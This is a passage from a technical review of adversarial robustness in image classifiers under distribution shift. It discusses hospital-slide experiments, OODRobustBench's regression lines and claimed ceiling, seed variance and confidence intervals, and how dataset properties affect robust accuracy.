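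When Alhamoud and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to the hospital images, certified accuracy against pixel changes also fell, by about four times as much as on PACS. The smoothed networks are different models, but their results make it less likely that the loss in AutoAttack accuracy comes only from the attack working better on the new images. The certified radii for rotation hardly changed, probably because a rotated tissue patch looks much like any other.

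The small fall in clean accuracy may be specific to these models. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a standard network trained from scratch on three of the hospitals had a clean accuracy of 96.6% on held-out patches from those hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two. Alhamoud and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on four hospitals instead of three, and either difference could explain why their networks did better.

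Alhamoud and colleagues claimed in an early abstract that adversarial training improved both accuracy and robustness in the unseen hospital. In a later abstract, they claim only a minimal effect on clean accuracy. This fits the table better, since PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points in both the source hospitals and the new one.

### AutoAttack with two classes

Standard AutoAttack can't run in full on this dataset, because the dataset has two classes and APGD-T needs at least four. Alhamoud and colleagues don't say how they configured AutoAttack, and the instructions published with their code include no special setting for two classes. They may have run APGD-CE, FAB and Square, or a smaller selection.

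For a network with ordinary gradients, the missing attack probably matters less than it would with ten classes. With two classes, let z_o be the logit of the wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient then simplifies to

∇ₓ CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ (z_y − z_o)

The factor 1 − p_y is positive, so it changes the length of the gradient but not the sign of any entry. PGD and APGD use only the signs, so they take the same steps with cross-entropy as with the margin between the two logits. The choice of loss made a large difference in the 2020 re-test partly because cross-entropy doesn't single out the most promising wrong class, but here there is only one wrong class. Cross-entropy can still fail if 1 − p_y rounds to zero.

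### Training seeds, attack seeds and test images

A figure such as 61.04 ± 4.53 is hard to interpret without knowing what changed between runs. The training seed, attack seed and choice of test images can each change the result, and an evaluator can measure their effects separately.

Training several networks with different seeds and attacking them all on the same images with the same settings shows how much the training seed affects the results. Alhamoud and colleagues start their networks from the same ImageNet weights, so the seed probably affects little more than the new final layer, the order of the images and the random starts of the training attack. These small differences affect accuracy much more in the unseen hospital. For the PGD-trained model, the standard deviation across seeds rises from 0.16 points in the source hospitals to 1.78 in the unseen one for clean accuracy, and from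 1.80 to 4.53 for AutoAttack accuracy.

Networks that look interchangeable on source images can therefore behave differently after a shift. This is a form of underspecification, in which the training data and validation score do not determine which of many different models training produces (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Koh and colleagues found that clean accuracy on the Camelyon17 test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten seeds of standard training. Their leaderboard requires ten seeds for Camelyon17 entries.

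Not every shift has this effect. In another WILDS dataset, the classifier must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and the test images come from new laboratory batches. Over three seeds, Koh and colleagues measured 35.9% accuracy on familiar batches and 29.9% on new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points in both cases. The number of runs an evaluation needs therefore depends on the dataset, and a small spread on source images does not guarantee a small spread on target images.

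More seeds give a better average for one type of model but don't remove differences between types. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares many types of model on Camelyon17. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy on the unseen hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%, and it still varied widely after averaging ten training runs for each model.

The attack seed determines the random starting points of PGD and AutoAttack and the squares that Square Attack tries. Its effect can be measured by attacking the same network and patches again with a new seed. A patch that fails in either run isn't robust, so the results shouldn't be averaged. If 610 of 1,000 patches survive one run, 609 survive another and 607 survive both, the best estimate of robust accuracy is 60.7%. Each training seed, by contrast, produces a separate network with its own robust accuracy, so an average over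 training seeds describes the training method.

The choice of test images adds sampling error. The standard test hospital supplies 85,054 patches. If they were independent, the standard error of a robust accuracy of 61% would be only 0.17 points. But 50 slides from five hospitals make an average of ten per hospital, and patches from one slide share the same patient and stain. If every slide supplies m patches and results within a slide have correlation r, the effective number of independent patches is about

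n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

With m = 8,505 and a correlation of 0.01, the 85,054 patches are equivalent to about 990 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.6 points. With a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to about 200, and the standard error is 3.4 points. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that similarity among patches from the same slide or hospital may help explain why Camelyon17 results vary so much.

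The score also depends on which hospital is used for testing. The single network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* scored 11 points higher in one held-out hospital than in the other. Testing repeated training runs in one hospital can't measure such differences, so the 61% is an estimate for that hospital and not for unseen hospitals in general.

Sampling error probably explains little of the 4.53-point standard deviation. If each run had used its own random sample of 1,000 independent patches, sampling would contribute a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Because the variances of independent errors add, this would account for 2.4 of the total variance of 20.5. If all runs used the same patches, sampling would contribute nothing to the spread.

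### PGD training and TRADES over four runs

Under AutoAttack in the unseen hospital, TRADES scored 67.58 ± 3.97 and PGD training scored 61.04 ± 4.53, a difference of 6.54 points. Alhamoud and colleagues report four runs with different seeds for their main table and say that the hospital experiment follows the same setup, so it probably also used four. Their 2023 workshop paper, which has no hospital results, gives three seeds in its description of the setup but four runs beside its results. It confirms that the figures after ± are standard deviations.

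If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( 4.53²/4 + 3.97²/4 ) = 3.01

With so few runs, the standard deviations are themselves uncertain, so the usual factor of 1.96 is too small. Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, takes the factor from Student's t distribution. Here it has about 5.9 degrees of freedom and the factor is 2.46. The 95% interval is therefore

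6.54 ± 2.46 × 3.01 = 6.54 ± 7.40

or roughly −1 to 14 points. The factor 1.96 would have given 0.6 to 12.4 and a false impression that the data rule out a tie. If there were only three runs per method, the interval would widen to about −3 to 16.

TRADES may still be the better method here, and this is more plausible because it also led under AutoAttack on the other four datasets at this ε. But the hospital data alone are compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one. With ten runs per method and the same means and spreads, the interval would be about 2.5 to 10.5 points.

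The individual results might settle the matter without any new training. If each PGD run had a matching TRADES run with the same seed, data split and test patches, one could subtract the results pair by pair and calculate the interval from the four differences. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would be about 2 to 11 points. With no correlation, it would be about −3 to 16, because four differences leave only three degrees of freedom. Published means and standard deviations aren't enough to calculate the correlation.

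The fall in robustness is much more certain than the ranking of the two methods. Over four runs, the PGD-trained model's AutoAttack accuracy in the unseen hospital has a 95% interval of about 54% to 68%, far below the model's 83% in the source hospitals.

### Spreads that raise doubts

For the TRADES models in the unseen hospital, the standard deviation of accuracy is 7.69 points under PGD but 3.97 under AutoAttack, and mean accuracy is 1.27 points higher under AutoAttack. Under PGD, the TRADES models are 3.8 points more accurate than the PGD-trained models, with an interval of roughly −8 to 15.

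The two spreads are hard to reconcile if both attacks ran on the same networks and patches, although they would not be suspicious on their own, since standard deviations from four runs are very imprecise. The attack gap would then average −1.27 points over the four runs, with a standard deviation of at least 7.69 − 3.97 = 3.72 points, because the standard deviations of two columns cannot differ by more than the standard deviation of their difference. Any four numbers with that mean and at least that standard deviation include one of −3.1 or lower. So in at least one run, PGD would have succeeded on at least 3% of the patches after every part of AutoAttack had failed on them.

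That is implausible for a working AutoAttack. As with the smaller reversals on PACS and VLCS, the two columns more likely come from different images or networks. The attack may also have been run in a two-class configuration that left out APGD-CE. Sampling error alone could produce a 7.69-point spread only if each run used about 38 independent patches, or more patches from very few slides.

Alhamoud and colleagues also repeated the experiments on the four DomainBed datasets at ε = 4/255, and some of those results are just as hard to interpret from averages.

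| Dataset | Training | Images | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | TRADES | Source | 56.94 ± 8.76 | 39.01 ± 5.87 | 40.93 ± 6.97 |
| OfficeHome | TRADES | Target | 40.54 ± 4.21 | 26.44 ± 0.92 | 26.33 ± 3.33 |
| TerraIncognita | PGD | Source | 66.29 ± 2.91 | 45.89 ± 6.38 | 51.84 ± 1.26 |
| PACS | PGD | Source | 90.68 ± 0.27 | 66.43 ± 0.85 | 67.95 ± 0.76 |
| PACS | PGD | Target | 70.97 ± 0.58 | 45.48 ± 1.85 | 45.51 ± 1.11 |
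| PACS | TRADES | Source | 66.71 ± 0.36 | 53.10 ± 0.88 | 53.32 ± 1.01 |
| PACS | TRADES | Target | 50.96 ± 1.27 | 35.23 ± 1.28 | 35.65 ± 1.80 |

The standard deviation of 8.76 points for OfficeHome is in clean accuracy on source images, which is normally the most stable figure. At ε = 2/255 it was 0.15 points. Four runs with accuracies of 61.3%, 61.3%, 61.3% and 43.8% would produce the published mean and standard deviation, and would mean that one run went wrong. Two runs at 64.5% and two at 49.4% would also produce them, but would mean that the method is unreliable. If each run's figure is an average over the four choices of target domain, this second pattern could come from just two of the 16 networks failing almost completely. A list of the individual accuracies would distinguish these cases.

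On TerraIncognita, the standard deviation of accuracy on source images is 6.38 points under AutoAttack, compared with 1.26 under PGD. If both columns cover the same runs, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy must have differed widely from run to run. For example, it could have been about 3 points in three runs and 14 in the fourth. A gap of 14 points would suggest that PGD failed badly on that network, perhaps because of masked gradients, and the average gap of 6 points would hide that failure.

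A small spread between seeds can also mislead, because rerunning the same training settings with new seeds does not reveal whether those settings were poorly chosen. On PACS, the clean accuracy of TRADES on source images falls from 91.16% at ε = 2/255 to 66.71% at 4/255. The runs agree closely, so an unlucky seed does not explain the drop. Under AutoAttack on target images, TRADES leads PGD training by 1.3 points at 2/255 but trails it by 10 points at 4/255. Training settings that suited the smaller ε may have been poor for the larger one.

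*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), the study behind DomainBed, warns that reported error bars often leave out the effect of such choices, so one method may beat another only because its hyperparameter search was luckier. It reports three full runs of its experiments, each with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. Its ± figures are standard errors, which for three runs are smaller than standard deviations by a factor of √3.

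## Predicting robustness on 23 shifts from 706 models

The experiments on PACS, animal cameras and hospital slides each compared only three training methods, while the main analysis of OODRobustBench covers 706 models. Li and colleagues find a strong linear relationship between source and target robustness on most shifts. They then extend the line to estimate the best robust accuracy that current training methods could reach on changed images, but this step is much less certain.

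### The models and the changed images

Of the 706 models, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks at 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. Another ten were trained against other kinds of attack, and five only to handle corrupted images. Li and colleagues took 187 models from RobustBench and other publications and trained the remaining 519 themselves. Many of their own models differ only in batch size, learning rate or a similar setting, so there are fewer than 706 independent cases. They dropped models whose clean and robust accuracies added up to less than 110%, which left 557.

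Each source dataset has four "natural" shifts, meaning sets of new images:

- For CIFAR-10, CIFAR10.1 and CIFAR10.2 are new test sets that imitate the original. CINIC has ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, and CIFAR10-R has artistic renditions of eight of them.
- For ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 is a new test set, ImageNet-A has photographs that are hard for a standard ResNet-50, and ImageNet-R has artistic renditions. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints.

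The two datasets also share the 15 corruptions, each at five severities. The total of 23 shifts counts the natural shifts of both datasets, so each model is tested on only 19 shifts, which make up 79 sets of images. These images are attacked with MM5 at the same ε as in training.

The benchmark's score for changed images is

R_shifted = ½ · (mean over 4 natural sets) + ½ · (mean over 75 corrupted sets)

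This gives each natural set 12.5% of the weight and each type of corruption 3.3%, so CIFAR10-R counts almost four times as much as fog. The weights affect the result because the losses differ between shifts. CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks lose 18 points of robust accuracy on average, but 38 on CIFAR10-R, 32 under reduced contrast, 30 in fog and 9 under Gaussian noise.

### Six changes of attack in the same score

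OODRobustBench also contains six threat shifts, in which only the attack changes. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, one raises ε to 12/255 and another uses an ℓ2 limit. ReColor alters the colours, and StAdv warps the image slightly. PPGD and LPA limit the change using a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a pixel norm.

The benchmark's overall "OOD" score averages robust accuracy on changed images under the familiar attack with robust accuracy on familiar images under changed attacks. It therefore doesn't measure how a model performs when the images change, or when both the images and the attack change.

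The table shows seven CIFAR-10 models. The first six, by Wang and colleagues (2023), Bai and colleagues (2023), Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), Wu and colleagues (2020), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Wong and colleagues (2020), were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The last, CARD-Deck by Diffenderfer and colleagues (2021), uses compressed networks and was trained only for corrupted images. Each arrow goes from the percentage on source images to the percentage on changed images.

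| Model | Clean | Robust | Robust, changed attacks | "OOD" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 93.25 → 76.04 | 70.76 → 44.49 | 35.80 | 40.14 |
| Bai and colleagues | 95.23 → 79.09 | 69.50 → 43.32 | 46.71 | 45.01 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 88.16 → 69.45 | 60.98 → 35.10 | 30.20 | 32.65 |
| Wu and colleagues | 88.25 → 69.82 | 60.14 → 38.20 | 31.39 | 34.80 |
| Pang and colleagues | 85.14 → 66.96 | 53.84 → 32.45 | 46.20 | 39.33 |
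| Wong and colleagues | 83.34 → 64.96 | 43.33 → 25.35 | 24.82 | 25.08 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.56 → 83.54 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The Pang model ranks 70th by source robustness but third by the "OOD" score, entirely because of the changed attacks. (This is not the same group's earlier defence, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to zero.) On changed images, the Pang model trails the Wu model by almost 6 points, yet the Wu model ranks only 27th. Similarly, the Bai model leads the Wang model by 5 points on the "OOD" score but trails it by 1 point on changed images.

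The headline losses also combine the effects of changed images and changed attacks. In their introduction, Li and colleagues report average falls in robust accuracy of 18 points for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 31 for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and 24 for ImageNet. In the same order, changed images alone cause average falls of 18, 20 and 27 points, and changed attacks cause falls of 18, 42 and 22. The ImageNet models therefore lose the most on changed images, but the combined figures make the ℓ2 models look the most vulnerable to distribution shift.

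### The loss for one strong model

The Wang model has the highest source robustness of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models. On changed images it loses 17.21 points of clean accuracy and 26.27 points of robust accuracy. The gap between its clean and robust accuracy widens from 22.5 to 31.6 points, and its retention, the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack, falls from 75.9% to 58.5%.

The two-term split from the first section attributes 13.1 points of the fall to clean accuracy and 13.2 to retention when clean accuracy changes first, or 10.1 and 16.2 when retention changes first. Improving clean accuracy on changed images would therefore help this model, but at least half of the fall would remain.

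Li and colleagues observe that models with higher source robustness lose more robustness under a shift, and conclude that progress on source images brings diminishing returns there. Their example compares a loss of 30 points for the Wang model with 18 for the Wong model, but the 30-point figure comes from the combined score. On changed images alone, the losses are 26.3 and 18.0 points. The Wang model loses more points mainly because its source robustness is higher, and it keeps a larger share of that robustness than the Wong model does, 63% compared with 59%.

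### A line for each shift

For each shift, Li and colleagues plot one point per model, with source robust accuracy R_s on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy R_t on the changed images on the vertical axis. They then fit a line:

R_t = b · R_s + a

The slope b is the number of points gained on the changed images for each point gained on the source images. R² is the share of the variation in R_t that the line explains, so it equals 1 if every model lies exactly on the line. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models. The last column gives each line's prediction for a model with perfect source robustness.

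| Changed images | Slope | Intercept | R², all models | R², published models only | Line at R_s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | −2.69 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR10.2 | 0.88 | −9.13 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR10.1 | 0.82 | −8.59 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 73.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 4.41 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 72.4 |
| Impulse noise | 0.65 | 2.66 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 67.7 |
| CINIC | 0.61 | −2.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 58.1 |
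| Fog | 0.49 | −7.40 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 41.6 |
| Contrast | 0.39 | −5.12 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR10-R | 0.25 | −4.60 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 20.4 |
| Natural average | 0.64 | −6.30 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 57.7 |
| Corruption average | 0.79 | −4.16 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 74.8 |
| Both averages combined | 0.71 | −5.23 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 65.8 |

The effect of a shift can be both severe and predictable. Robust accuracy falls furthest on CIFAR10-R, where a 10-point gain in robust accuracy on source images corresponds to a gain of only 2.5 points, but the linear fit still explains 93% of the variation. Gaussian noise does little damage to most models, yet source robustness predicts that damage poorly.

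On ImageNet, the combined line has a slope of 0.49 and an R² of 0.96. The fit is worst on ImageNet-A, with an R² of 0.65 and a slope of only 0.023. R² is 0.83 for fog, 0.86 for contrast and 0.79 for impulse noise.

On its website, OODRobustBench argues that the trend in robust accuracy doesn't simply repeat the trend in clean accuracy that earlier studies found, because clean and robust accuracy usually trade off against each other. The models in the table above don't support that argument very well, since the Wang model beats the Wong model by a wide margin on both. The regressions give better evidence for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models. Source clean accuracy explains only 12% of the variation in their shifted robust accuracy, so the robust trend there can't be a by-product of clean accuracy. On ImageNet it explains 75%, and the two trends are much harder to separate.

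The website also compares the result with a similar, earlier analysis in RobustBench, which found linear trends with 39 models and three shifts on CIFAR-10. All 39 models were ResNets or the closely related WideResNets. A linear trend that holds across many architectures and training methods is more informative, although the many near-copies in the new collection partly offset this advantage.

### Why R² depends on the choice of models

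The fit is worse among the published models than in the whole collection. Under Gaussian noise, R² falls from 0.86 to 0.35 when Li and colleagues leave out the networks they trained themselves. Some decline is inevitable, because R² depends on how widely the models are spread along the line as well as how far they lie from it. If s is the standard deviation of source robustness and v is the variance of the distances from the line, then

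R² = b²s² / (b²s² + v)

Li and colleagues' own models are mostly weaker than the published ones, so including them widens the spread s. If leaving them out halved s while b and v stayed the same, R² would fall from 0.86 to only about 0.61. For R² to fall to 0.35, s would have to shrink to 30% of its original size. The published models therefore probably also lie further from the line.

Li and colleagues suggest this. Published models use more varied training methods than their own networks, which cover 20 architectures but only four training methods. Every collapse they observed under noise was in a published model, so variety in training seems to weaken the relation more than variety in architecture does.

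The column for strong published models is therefore the relevant one for someone choosing among them. Its value for the combined average is still 0.97, so the line is a good guide to overall performance on this set of shifts. For noise and contrast, the line is not a substitute for running the attack on those images.

### The predicted limit of 66%

Li and colleagues extend each line to a hypothetical model that classifies every source image correctly under attack. The two averages for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ give

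natural images: 0.64 × 100 − 6.30 = 57.7

corrupted images: 0.79 × 100 − 4.16 = 74.8

combined: (57.7 + 74.8) / 2 ≈ 66

The corresponding figures are 71% for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and 43% for ImageNet. Li and colleagues call them upper limits on what existing methods can achieve and argue that better results on changed images require new methods. The separate lines agree with the combined one, but this adds no support because least-squares lines fitted to the same models always average in this way.

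"Upper limit" is too strong a term, because a regression line gives the expected result for a given source robustness, and many existing models already lie above it. Even if the relation stayed linear up to 100%, a model with 100% source robustness could exceed the 66% that the line predicts.

The extrapolation works well over a short distance. Li and colleagues report results for 20 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Eleven have source robustness above 62%, and eight of the others have at most 60.1%, leaving out the Rade model, which collapses under noise. A line fitted to those eight predicts the shifted robustness of all eleven stronger models to within 1.4 points, although the strongest is more than 10 points beyond the fitted range. Including the Rade model raises the largest error to 2.3 points. The set is small and selected, but the result suggests that the next few points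 of progress will follow the line.

The limit requires an extrapolation about three times as long, from 70.8% to 100%, and on ImageNet from 59.8% to 100%. A different curve can look almost the same over the observed range and end somewhere else entirely. For example,

Φ⁻¹(R_t) = 0.81 · Φ⁻¹(R_s) − 0.56

with accuracies written as fractions, stays within 2 points of the combined line for source robustness between 30% and 70%. At 90% it predicts 68% instead of 59%, and as source robustness approaches 100%, so does shifted robustness. *Accuracy on the Line* also transforms accuracies before fitting its lines. The R² of 0.99 favours the straight line within the observed range, but can't rule out a bend further on.

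Some of the lines predict negative robust accuracy at the lower end. The combined CIFAR-10 line does so for any model with less than 7% source robustness. On ImageNet, the line for fog predicts −0.5% for Salman2020Do_R18, a published model with 25.5% source robustness under MM5 and one of the ten in the attack comparison. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the relation must flatten at the lower end and become steeper later. On ImageNet-A, the rank correlation is 0.91 but R² is 0.65, which would happen if shifted robustness rose consistently with source robustness but along a curve. In such cases a straight line may put the limit too low.

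The limit also depends on which datasets count as shifts. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats ImageNet-v2 as familiar data, whereas OODRobustBench treats it as a natural shift. The lines for the four natural ImageNet sets reach 78% for ImageNet-v2, 49% for ImageNet-R, 24% for ObjectNet and 2% for ImageNet-A. Leaving out ImageNet-v2 lowers the natural average from 38% to 25% and the combined limit from 43% to about 36%.

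Li and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2024 version that they verified the prediction that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift. Their tests of particular training techniques show that most models stay close to the line, but the line is untested near 100% because no model exists there. The evidence supports a forecast that small gains in source robustness will bring smaller gains on changed images, but it does not establish 66% as a ceiling.

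### Effective robustness

Adversarial effective robustness measures how far a model lies above or below the line:

E = R_t − (b · R_s + a)

A positive E means the model is more robust on changed images than its source robustness would predict. For the combined CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ line, the published values of E imply a slope of 0.713 before rounding. With that slope, the Wang model's predicted robust accuracy on changed images is 45.2%. Its actual robust accuracy is 44.49%, so its E is about −0.7, even though it has the highest robust accuracy on changed images in the table above.

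A model can also have higher effective robustness (E) than another but classify fewer of the changed images correctly under attack. Among ImageNet models from one study, a vision transformer (ViT-B) has 45.90% source robustness and 18.01% robustness on changed images, which gives E = 1.51. A ConvNeXt-B network has 56.02% and 21.74%, which gives E = 0.33. The transformer's E is higher because its lower source robustness leads to a lower predicted robustness on the changed images.

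CARD-Deck is the extreme case. From its source robustness of 1.00%, the line predicts a shifted robustness of −4.5%, so its actual 0.50% counts as an effective robustness of +5.0. That is higher than any value Li and colleagues report for changed images in their tests of training techniques, but it is meaningless because the line doesn't apply to models with almost no robustness.

Those techniques produced values between −1.9 and +1.5 points. Extra synthetic training data, for example, raised a large CIFAR-10 network's shifted robustness from 35.90% to 42.76%, but raised its E only from 0.30 to 0.74. Nearly all the improvement came from higher source robustness, which still benefits the user. A model trained with VR, a method that penalises variation in the network's response to different attacks, had 49.92% source robustness and 31.84% shifted robustness, compared with 52.42% and 31.55%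 for a PGD-trained model. The VR model's E was 2.1 points higher, but its shifted robustness was only 0.3 points higher.

The comparison is also confounded because the VR and PGD networks come from different studies. Each result describes a single trained network, so small differences in E could come from the training seed.

### A collapse under noise that the average hides

The Rade model lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise. The average losses for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models were 9, 12 and 8 points. The Rade model's robust accuracy was 61% on source images but only about 15% under Gaussian noise, whereas the line for that corruption predicts 46%.

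RobustBench has three other models trained with the same method, including a smaller network that also used synthetic data, and none of them collapsed, so the method alone does not explain the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect the implementation or the course of that training run. They also found unusually large losses under noise in every model they tested that had trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, which both alter training images at random. An operation that both use might be responsible, but they didn't isolate it.

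The model's large losses on noise barely change its combined score. Its robust accuracy on changed images is 35.10%, about 3 points below the predicted value. Its three noise losses exceed the average losses by 37, 31 and 30 points, a total of 98. Each type of corruption has a weight of 1/30, so these excess losses lower the combined score by 3.3 points, which accounts for the whole shortfall. A model that is slightly weaker everywhere can get the same score as one that fails badly on noise, so users who expect noisy images need the result for each corruption.

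### Clean accuracy under shift and robust accuracy at source

Most benchmarks measure robustness to attacks and to shifts separately. Croce and colleagues keep one set of leaderboards for adversarial attacks and another for common corruptions, where the score is accuracy without an attack, averaged over corruption types and severities. Liu and colleagues also measure the two separately in ARES-Bench, which covers 55 ImageNet models. They find that, for a given architecture, adversarial training improves accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on most of the shifted datasets. The two scores can therefore rank models differently, and neither measures how many shifted images a model would still classify correctly under attack.

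The corruption column alone can be a poor guide to robustness under shift. CARD-Deck's clean accuracy on changed images is 83.54%, 7.5 points above the Wang model's, but its robust accuracy on those images is 0.50%, compared with 44.49% for the Wang model. In this case, a reader who also knew that CARD-Deck's source robustness is 1.00% would expect the failure.

Two other models show that even both columns together are not enough to determine robustness on changed images. The Wu model is 3.1 points more robust than the Rade model on these images, and the difference is probably far larger under Gaussian noise. Yet the two models have similar source robustness (60.14% for Wu and 60.98% for Rade) and similar clean accuracy on changed images (69.82% and 69.45%). From the Rade model's two columns alone, its shifted robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 69.45%. The fitted line narrows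 that range considerably for the average over many shifts, but only because Li and colleagues had already attacked hundreds of similar models on the changed images.

For the same reason, the 2025 and 2026 studies that test attacks and shifts separately, such as *EasyRobust*, can't confirm or revise the line. The models behind the fit date from 2023 or earlier. Running the same 79 sets of images on the CIFAR-10 models trained since then on 300 million images would directly test whether the line still holds.

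## Why the same ε is not the same test on two datasets

Li and colleagues attacked foggy images, blurred images and artistic renditions with the same ε as the source images, and Alhamoud and colleagues also used one ε for both domains. A shared ε lets the attacker alter each pixel value by up to the same amount on every dataset, but that amount may do little harm on one dataset and a great deal on another, even when a network has been trained on each of them.

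### Redrawn digits and photographs

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made new versions of two standard datasets without changing what the images show. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nearly every pixel is black or white. To make the digits less binary, they averaged each pixel over a square of s × s pixels and then kept the higher of the original and averaged values. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate values. To make them more binary, they applied a "saturation" formula to every value x:

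x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. A larger p pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1, and a smaller p pulls them towards mid-grey. For example, a value of 0.52 becomes 0.60 at p = 4 and 0.72 at p = 8.

For each version, Ding and colleagues trained one network on clean images and another with PGD adversarial training. They attacked the second with PGD, using 40 steps at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 10 steps at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in percent and the retention calculated from them.

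| Images | Standard training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only black and white | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 99% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 | 96% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 | 91% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 | 51% |
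| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 99% |

Going from the original photographs to p = 8 lowers a standard network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raises the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy by 35 points.

Each network was trained and attacked on the same version of the dataset, unlike the networks in the experiments on unseen domains above. The result therefore shows that robust accuracy depends on the dataset as well as the training method, not that a fixed model fails on new images.

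Ding and colleagues used only PGD, and a stronger attack might lower some of these figures. A network trained on strongly saturated images may learn to treat each pixel as either dark or light, which would flatten the gradients that PGD follows, just as a defence that rounds pixel values does. For black-and-white digits, at least, the high robustness is real. Ding and colleagues trained a separate network with a certified method, which guaranteed a robust accuracy of 97.0% on these digits, compared with only 62.3% on the original ones. Black-and-white images can be this robust because rounding each pixel removes any perturbation with ε below 0.5.

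Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, showed a similar contrast. Standard training reached 92.7% clean accuracy, and PGD training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to their outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3% but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

### Four explanations

A reversible change to the images can't affect the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier can undo the change first. It can affect the best possible robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues give an example in which every pixel value is random and uniform between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds ½. In another, it depends on whether the average of all the values does. A perfect classifier exists for both. In the first task, the attacker can spoil only images whose first value lies within ε of ½, a share of 2ε, or 6.3% at 8/255.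 In the second, the attacker can push every value the same way, and the share is at least

1 − 1/(4dε²)

where d is the number of values. For an image of CIFAR-10's size, d is 3,072 and the share is at least 92%.

For real images, Ding and colleagues tested four possible explanations. One was that the attacker has fewer options on saturated images, because a pixel at 0 or 1 can change in only one direction. When they let the attack leave the valid range, robust accuracy fell only from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original photographs and did not change at p = 16, so they rejected this explanation.

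Distance between classes alone can't account for the differences in robust accuracy, although the two rose together across most versions. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until their distances matched those of smoothed digits. At one such distance, robust accuracy was 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones.

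Quadrupling the network's width did not close the gap between versions. It lowered robust accuracy on the original photographs from 45.5% to 43.2% and raised it at p = 8 from 74.9% to 78.1%. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the number of training images and was still rising at the full training set. Robust accuracy may therefore differ between datasets partly because robust training needs more data on some than on others.

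*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) relates the loss under attack to a measurable property of the dataset, "label sharpness", which is high when similar images often have different labels. Networks trained on sharper datasets lost more under attack, and medical datasets were typically sharper than natural ones. The study used single-step FGSM, so the correlation needs checking with a stronger attack.

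### Separating the dataset from the shift

These results suggest a control for experiments on new domains. Write R(s→t) for the robust accuracy of a model trained on domain s and attacked on domain t. Then

R(s→s) − R(s→t) = [R(s→s) − R(t→t)] + [R(t→t) − R(s→t)]

The first bracket is the difference in robust accuracy between the datasets when a model is trained on each. The second is the accuracy lost by not training on the target. If robust accuracy is 60% on the source and 30% on the target, and the same method trained on the target reaches 45%, then half of the 30-point drop would remain even without any shift between training and test. The two training sets should be about the same size, since more data can raise robust accuracy.

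Li and colleagues have no such control, so some of the 32 points that CIFAR-10 models lost under reduced contrast might remain after training on low-contrast images. This problem affects the averages for PACS and the animal cameras less, because each domain is used as the target in turn and the source and target averages therefore cover the same four domains. The collapse on the animal cameras is therefore mostly a failure to transfer between domains. PACS and OfficeHome contain different domains, so a comparison between them at 2/255 does not avoid the problem in this way.

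### What 8/255 amounts to

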